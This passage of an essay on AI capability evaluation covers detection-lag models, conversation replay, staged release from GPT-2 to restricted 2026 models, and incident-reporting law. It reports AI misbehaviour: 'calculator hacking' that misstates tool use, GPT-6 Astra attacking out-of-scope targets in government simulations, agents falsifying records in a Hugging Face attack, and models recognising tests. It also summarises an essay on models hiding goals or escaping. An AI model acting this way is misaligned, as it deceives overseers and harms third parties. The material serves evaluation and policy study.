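However, nobody has shown that skills are spread out in this way, and Böhme and Falk say their law fails if all the bugs are equally likely or only one is left. They also estimated the effect of extra machines without running them, by calculating from recorded runs how soon the fuzzer would have made the same discoveries if it had worked two, four or eight times as fast. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, so more machines would be needed in practice.

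People are also much less random than fuzzers. When Böhme and Falk asked security specialists about the results, one replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, because a better fuzzer can make it orders of magnitude easier to find. The same is true of skills in AI models. "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's arithmetic more than any number of extra queries in the old format could have. If the law holds for skills, testers with a fixed budget should spend more of it on better elicitation and less on repeating existing methods.

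### Noticing a threshold late

Companies also test successive models, each usually more capable than the last, and many promise to act when a model crosses a danger threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late tests might detect that a threshold has been crossed.

They put all danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Tests at each level have a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect danger at that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected something. Tests can miss a skill but are assumed never to report one that isn't there, so the estimate is never above the true danger.

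Suppose the threshold is at 5, AI systems become more dangerous by one unit per time step, and the sensitivity is a constant k. When the true level has reached y, the chance that no test has yet detected the crossing is

e^(−k(y − 5))

Bova and colleagues compare a good set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. Their results fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The good tests detect the crossing half a step late on average, and the weaker tests detect it 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests also have an 8 per cent chance of not detecting it before the scale ends at 10.

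The results get worse if testers have no suitable tests for the most dangerous systems. When the sensitivity of both sets drops to 0.1 above level 6, the good tests miss the crossing about 9 per cent of the time and the weaker ones about 40 per cent. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, both miss it more than 80 per cent of the time. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. If every test were at the threshold, testers could not see the danger rising towards it and would have little time to prepare.

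They also argue that competition between companies shortens the time for testing and reduces investment in new tests. In their simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but the error grows suddenly once models overtake the tests it paid for. A company could therefore shorten its test periods for several releases without any visible effect.

The model cannot show how late real tests are, because its lags are in steps of AI progress, not months, and its numbers are only for illustration. Bova and colleagues say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and found it hard to work out what sensitivity the results implied.

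### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million conversations between users and four GPT-5 models, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had the next model write the reply, and used another AI model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecast with what happened.

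When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the forecast got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. In categories where OpenAI also had its usual set of difficult prompts, the forecast was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers expected to beat the simple guess that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model, but their main statistical test did not show that they had. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the test system and the real one, which they think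 engineers can reduce.

Outsiders can use a version of the method without OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI conversations. OpenAI says it has begun using the simulations in its pre-release safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

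Simulations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes ways to measure rare behaviour in models whose internal probabilities testers cannot see.

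### Skills that nobody has named

Fuzzers can find a bug that nobody has imagined, because any crash counts as a bug. AI models have no equivalent of a crash. A hazardous answer looks much like any other, so somebody has to recognise the hazard.

Methods like these can estimate how often a named behaviour will occur, but they cannot forecast a skill that nobody has named. Jones and colleagues have to specify the behaviour before they can measure its probability, and Bova and colleagues assume that testers have a test for each level of danger. For photo location, someone at OpenAI would first have had to list it as a danger and decide how precise a location would count.

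Replaying conversations partly solves this problem. OpenAI's system counts known kinds of misbehaviour and also has an AI auditor search the replies for new ones. Williams and colleagues found that the auditor would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, although nobody was tracking it then. But they already knew about the behaviour when they ran this check, and it was fairly common. They call the result limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003 per cent of conversations, and an audit after release found none. At a million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 30 times a day.

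The auditor was also looking for misconduct by the model, such as deception. A helpful answer to someone who wants to find a stranger's house involves no such misconduct, so an auditor might miss it. The simulation leaves out conversations with file attachments, which presumably include uploaded photos. It also leaves out use through the API and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, where much of the security work likely takes place.

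Even with all of those included, the old conversations contain only what people thought to ask the old model. Few people asked GPT-4o to locate photos before the o3 craze, so a simulation based on GPT-4o conversations from that time would have included few such requests.

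## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019 and the restricted models of 2026

Testing a new model on past questions can't show what new questions people will ask, so a developer who wants to know how people will use the model eventually has to let some of them try it. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or a weaker version of the model, and uses the time between stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), stages have no standard length, but serious research on social harms usually takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

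### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019. The company had trained four versions of this text generator but published only the smallest, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* how the company released the rest over the next nine months.

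| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and a revised report |

OpenAI arranged for four outside institutions to study GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its output after someone had trained the model further. Partners signed a legal agreement to get the model, or used an interface that let them generate text without having a copy.

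The agreement required a partner to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Negotiating these terms took a lot of work, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that each extra partner made a leak more likely.

The Cornell researchers gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and picked out the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles. In a second study, without hand-picking, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. Readers who noticed mistakes often believed the story anyway because it sounded plausible.

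The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it quickly picked up each ideology and produced consistent text. The further training also made its output much harder to recognise for GROVER, a detector built by other researchers. GROVER still caught a small share of the generated text and almost never flagged human writing, so an investigator with many posts from one network would have had some grounds for suspicion.

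Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to tell from human writing. OpenAI's simple detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest version and 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By November the company had a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version.

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but most of them showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the press coverage in February. They found a small number of explicit plans for misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

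By November, withholding the full model offered less protection than it had in February, because two researchers who had studied at Brown University had published a similar model in August. A student in Munich had planned to do the same until other researchers talked him out of it. OpenAI released the full model, citing its partners' findings and the lack of visible misuse.

### What the GPT-2 stages could not have found

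Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it on their own computer, so OpenAI had no record of what people typed into the released versions. It could see only what people said in the places it was watching, and would have missed a spammer who kept quiet. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring did not rule out misuse, especially by states and sophisticated criminal groups, which are hard to observe even with expert help.

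Staged release was also a poor way to find skills that only the largest version had. OpenAI used findings from smaller versions to decide what to do with larger ones, which works for qualities that change gradually, such as how credible a news story sounds. It would not have worked for three-digit addition, which appeared abruptly in larger versions of GPT-3. Defences also became outdated quickly, because a detector trained on a smaller version's text did worse on a larger version's.

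Some early findings were wrong. In August OpenAI reported that the 774-million-parameter version sometimes wrote better text than the full model. After more tests, it reported in November that the full model was generally better.

GPT-2's users were inventive enough to find hidden skills, but they needed a better model. AI Dungeon, the game whose players helped discover step-by-step prompting in GPT-3, already used GPT-2 in 2019. That technique did little or nothing for models much smaller than the full GPT-3, and GPT-2 was more than a hundred times smaller.

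It is hard to tell whether the staged release worked. No wave of GPT-2 misuse followed, but that might be because the model was too weak to be worth misusing. If a serious problem had appeared in December, OpenAI could not have taken the model back.

### The restricted models of 2026

In 2026 developers staged releases by limiting who could use a model, rather than by releasing a smaller one first. They gave selected organisations the strongest version, with fewer restrictions, and later gave the public a version with more safeguards.

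Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In April, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, mainly to find and fix software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. The public first got access to a model of that class in June, with Fable 5, about two months after the partners.

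The partner stage produced thousands of reports of software flaws, so people learned a great deal about a skill that Anthropic already knew the model had. They learned little about the classifiers that later guarded Fable 5, and the dispute over those classifiers began within days of the public launch.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much shorter first stage for most purposes. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get access from 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and business customers would follow "over the coming days". The restricted stage has no end date for hacking. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the public version refuses advanced requests in that field, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking skills.

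The most worrying published result about Astra came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The institute published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began giving customers access.

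Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and said it would go to a wider group soon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) described the first users as trusted cyber defenders, who would get a version without the guardrails on hacking. Google's own teams got it too, and Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

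According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google wanted the early testers to help it improve its defences against misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the sandboxes that contain the model. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that free users were still excluded.

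| Model | First outside users | Time until wider access | Main published finding from the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners, April 2026 | About two months, through a successor with classifiers | Thousands of software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, 3 September 2026 | Days for most uses, no date for advanced hacking | Unrequested attacks in a government simulation |
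| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders, 30 September 2026 | 13 days for paying users | A flaw in hospital software |

Argon found the hospital flaw when the security company Wiz used it to scan public infrastructure. Google said that earlier frontier models had missed the flaw, which exposed sensitive personal information, but did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed it. Google reported the flaw in its first announcement, so the two weeks of restricted access that followed did not lead to its discovery. By mid-October the new examples in the press were about usefulness, such as a 35 per cent rise in the amount of code that Google's agents submitted.

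Google's 217-page safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers monitoring after launch, closing abusers' accounts and trusted access, as well as tests for weapons, hacking and manipulation. In a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Google could not rule out that the model had crossed several of the company's danger thresholds. He also reports that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise a test, though the evidence on how much this mattered was mixed. Argon's ability to recognise tests makes its real use more informative than the tests, provided that somebody monitors that use.

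### What two weeks can reveal

A simple calculation gives the most that a stage like Argon's could find. Suppose a company admits 10,000 users who each send 20 queries a day for 14 days. That is 2.8 million queries. If a behaviour turns up on average once in N queries, the chance of at least one occurrence is close to

1 − e^(−2,800,000/N)

For a behaviour that occurs one time in a million, this is 1 − e^(−2.8), or 94 per cent. For one that occurs one time in ten million, it is 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24 per cent.

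An occurrence reveals a behaviour only if somebody recognises it, and the user may have no reason to report it. If monitoring detects one occurrence in ten, the effective rate falls by a factor of ten, and the chance of learning about the rarer behaviour is 1 − e^(−0.028), or about 2.8 per cent.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that it appears during the stage | Chance that someone recognises it | Occurrences a day with 10 million users |
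|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 queries | Almost certain | 94% | 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 94% | 24% | 200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 24% | 2.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2.8% | 0.3% | 2 |

A longer stage doesn't help much. The company would need about 30 million queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the one-in-ten-million behaviour even once, and these 10,000 users would take 150 days to make them. Few companies would wait that long, and if only one in ten occurrences were recognised, the wait would be more than four years.

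The small stage does limit the damage. Among 10,000 users, the one-in-ten-million behaviour would happen about once every 50 days. Among 10 million users, it would happen 20 times a day, and if one in ten occurrences were recognised, the company would probably learn of it within a day. But if the company then took 16 days to respond, as X did with Grok, the behaviour would happen another 320 times.

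Widening access in several steps gives some of both benefits. Suppose the company starts with 10,000 users and multiplies that number by ten every two weeks. The chance that someone recognises the behaviour is about 3 per cent in the first stage, 24 per cent in the second and 94 per cent in the third, so the company would most likely catch it by the end of the sixth week. With a million users at that stage, the behaviour happens twice a day rather than 20 times, and it would happen about 32 more times during a 16-day response.

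These figures are based on the assumption that each query has the same small chance of producing the behaviour, whoever sends it. That suits a model that occasionally goes wrong by itself, but it poorly describes behaviour that depends on a user having a particular idea. If one person in 20,000 would ever think of the request that brings out a hidden skill, a group of 10,000 has only a 39 per cent chance of including such a person, even if the stage lasts a year. A group of 10 million would include about 500. For skills of this kind, the number and variety of users matter far more than the number of days.

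### Why chosen users explore differently

Early users rarely represent the general public. Google first gave access to Argon through its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. The organisation may give access only to its own security staff, must track what they do, and can't share the model with anyone else. Staff may study malware or simulate attacks that the target has authorised, but only for defence or academic research.

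These restrictions are sensible if the aim is to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but they also exclude most of the people who found the harmful uses of o3 and Grok. A security analyst at a hospital is unlikely to upload a stranger's selfie to find out where it was taken, or to request an image of a colleague in a bikini, particularly when her employer is logging the session.

Specialists do recognise more of what they see. Heelan could spot one real new flaw among dozens of false reports because he had spent years looking at such code. If experts recognise half of the dangerous behaviours in their own field and ordinary users recognise a tenth, a company can learn as much about that field from a small group of experts as from a group of ordinary users five times the size. A restricted stage is therefore a reasonable way to measure a skill the developer already worries about,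 but a poor way to find one that nobody has thought of.

Early users may also hesitate to report bad news if the company decides who gets the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a large survey, made this point about auditors and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. It also argued that a board would choose more varied users, because a company is likely to pick organisations whose uses it can already imagine. A board might choose a disability charity, a local newspaper and a secondary school. But using a board would make leaks harder to prevent, and the company would have to trust it with commercial secrets. None of the three releases in 2026 used such a board.

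### The arguments over delay

OpenAI calls widening access in steps iterative deployment. The argument for it is that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from tests, and that it is better to learn them while the model is weak or has few users. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that releasing GPT-2 in stages would give other people time to adapt. Researchers could work on detection, and the public could learn to be a little more suspicious of what it read.

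AI Futures Notes argued in about June 2026 that holding a model back from the public altogether could do more harm than good.

A check just before public release may come too late, because a company uses its newest model internally first, increasingly to build the next one. If that model pursues goals its developers did not intend, or serves a few people at the top of the company, it can pass the same goals on to its successor. A successor powerful enough to seize control might hide its intentions in tests, escape, or persuade people to release it, and the company would be under pressure from competitors to release it anyway.

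Delaying a model's release widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Governments and voters have less time to react, power becomes more concentrated, and outsiders can't use the best model for safety research or to defend themselves. The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests releasing each one to the public before the company uses it for that research.

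AI Futures Notes acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists for a few weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because a long delay can end in a sudden jump that nobody has prepared for. Biological weapons may be a stronger reason for caution than hacking, because defence against them is harder and refusing requests does less harm to defenders. Public release also helps competitors speed up their own AI research, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest disadvantage. The author expected the benefits of release to outweigh the harms but was far from confident.

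Later events support part of the argument. Delaying public release did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face about three weeks after the essay. However, that attack was not a takeover, and it does not show that goals pass from one model to the next, which the rest of the argument depends on.

The essay also held that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The evidence since then is mixed. Attacks on known flaws had not visibly sped up by autumn, even with GLM 5.3 openly available, so an earlier release might have been tolerable. But defenders had a four-month head start on GLM 5.3, which may be part of the reason. A model could also enable a great deal of ordinary crime without posing a risk of global catastrophe.

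Restricted access gave defenders a head start, but by November maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Defenders were learning of flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. A longer period of restricted access would help only if more people were available to write and install patches.

AI Futures Notes guesses that giving a model to a limited group of partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. That seems too strong for hacking skills, because the partners did find serious flaws. It is more convincing for skills that nobody has foreseen, because of who the partners are, as explained above. But when the public finds a dangerous skill, some users find it by harming people, as happened with Grok.

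### Open weights and leaks

These arguments depend on the developer being able to reverse a release, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. A developer can stage an open release only by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by offering the model through its own servers before publishing the weights.

The second method requires good security. Stability AI tried it in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after people first got access through the company's servers. That is about the length of Argon's restricted stage. Stability AI had planned to publish the weights anyway, so the leak only shortened its restricted stage. A company that meant to keep its weights private would also lose control of the model.

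### Duties to report after release

If most dangerous skills are discovered after release, developers' duties after release matter. Three sets of rules require the largest developers to report serious events. The European Union's AI Act sets a general reporting requirement, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to resemble California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

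| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
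| New York, RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours |

The deadlines run from the day the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it, so they don't shorten the time before that. The nine days that OpenAI took to detect the Hugging Face attack would not have counted toward a deadline.

None of the incident rules covers a newly found skill by itself. In California a critical safety incident means one of four things:

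- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

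Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been hurt. It covers deceptive conduct by the model rather than the model's abilities, and it excludes tests designed to provoke that deception. If a user showed that a public model could help a novice make a nerve agent, California's law would not require the developer to report it as an incident unless someone was harmed.

The EU Code comes closer through a separate duty. A company that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. The Code's examples include new tools, changes in how people use the model, near misses, and better test methods that make the old results unreliable. A major new skill found by users would presumably qualify. The company has a "reasonable" time to write the update, then five business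 days to send it. Its most capable models need an update at least every six months even if nothing has undermined the explanation. The public does not automatically see the reports or updates.

The American laws have something similar at release but not after it. AI Futures Notes points out that SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk assessments before selling a new frontier model, and that the RAISE Act will do the same. California also requires this when a developer substantially modifies a model. Neither requirement applies when users find a skill in an unmodified model. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. These might have included some of the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June.

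Several of the earlier cases would not have triggered an incident report under any of these rules. These include the widespread use of o3 to locate photos and Heelan's discovery that o3 could find an unknown flaw in Linux. Amazon's method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would not have counted either, at least until someone used it to do damage. The Grok images probably would have counted in the EU, as serious harm to people's rights or health, but not in California.

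The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, though OpenAI could have argued that the Code does not cover a prototype it never meant to sell. The attack might fit California's fourth category because some agents falsified records of what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. These laws mostly don't cover significant jailbreaks, and Anthropic's promise to report them quickly to the US government applies only to that company.

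### Correcting a model already in use

Reporting is useful only if someone can act on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It considers cases where the tests before release missed something and cases where the model became more dangerous afterwards because people found better tools or prompts for it.

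They list five kinds of correction: a developer can restrict who may use the model, how often they may use it, which features they get or what they may use it for, or it can shut the model down. In 2026, X restricted who could use Grok's image replies, and Anthropic restricted a feature when it added a classifier to Fable 5. Fable 5 was shut down in June, which is the most drastic of the five corrections.

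O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding such things in advance. Their process, borrowed from computer security, has four steps. A company prepares by working out what could go wrong and who may order a correction. It monitors the model, carries out the correction when necessary, and then restores the service and studies what happened. Preparation includes listing customers, such as emergency services, who would keep their access or get a fallback if everyone else lost it. With that list and a way to check identities, a company would have options other than switching a model off for everyone.

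One of their invented scenarios closely resembles the real cases. A company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. The old limit had kept an existing kind of agent software from working properly, and the new one makes it practical. Soon people are using the agents for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except essential customers, and lifts it months later after adding new controls. The model itself had not changed, but a test on release day would have missed the danger because nobody could yet run the software for long enough.

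Corrections get harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build on it. A company that withdraws an established model may break its customers' products, lose them to a rival and expose itself to lawsuits, so they suggest that regulators or the industry set common rules. A staged release also helps, because a company can withdraw a model from 10,000 testers much more easily than from 10 million customers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that none of these corrections works on an open-weight model.

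### Reports from outsiders

All these plans depend on the developer hearing about the problem. The person who finds a hazardous skill is often a hobbyist, an academic or a security researcher. They may not know whom to tell, or may fear being sued or blocked for breaking the terms of service.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed to fix this with practices from software security. Researchers would follow agreed rules about how far their testing may go, and would submit a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not just conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared body would pass each report to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's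 model often works on others.

Parts of this exist. Anthropic has a programme for suspected cyber jailbreaks, and California's law requires the state to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. But the programme covers only one field at one company, and the law covers only the four kinds of incident. Neither would cover a finding that a model could work out strangers' home addresses from their photos.

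Disclosure rules borrowed from software security are also hard to apply to AI models. Software flaws are customarily kept secret for 90 days so that somebody can patch them, but a developer may not be able to remove a skill from a model without making the model worse at legitimate work. If several companies' models share a dangerous skill, publishing a report of it on a fixed date would alert attackers whether or not anyone had a remedy. Early publication suits a skill like working out where a photo was taken, because people can protect themselves by being careful about what they post. A recipe for a pathogen would need a different rule, and the shared body would have to decide which rule applies.
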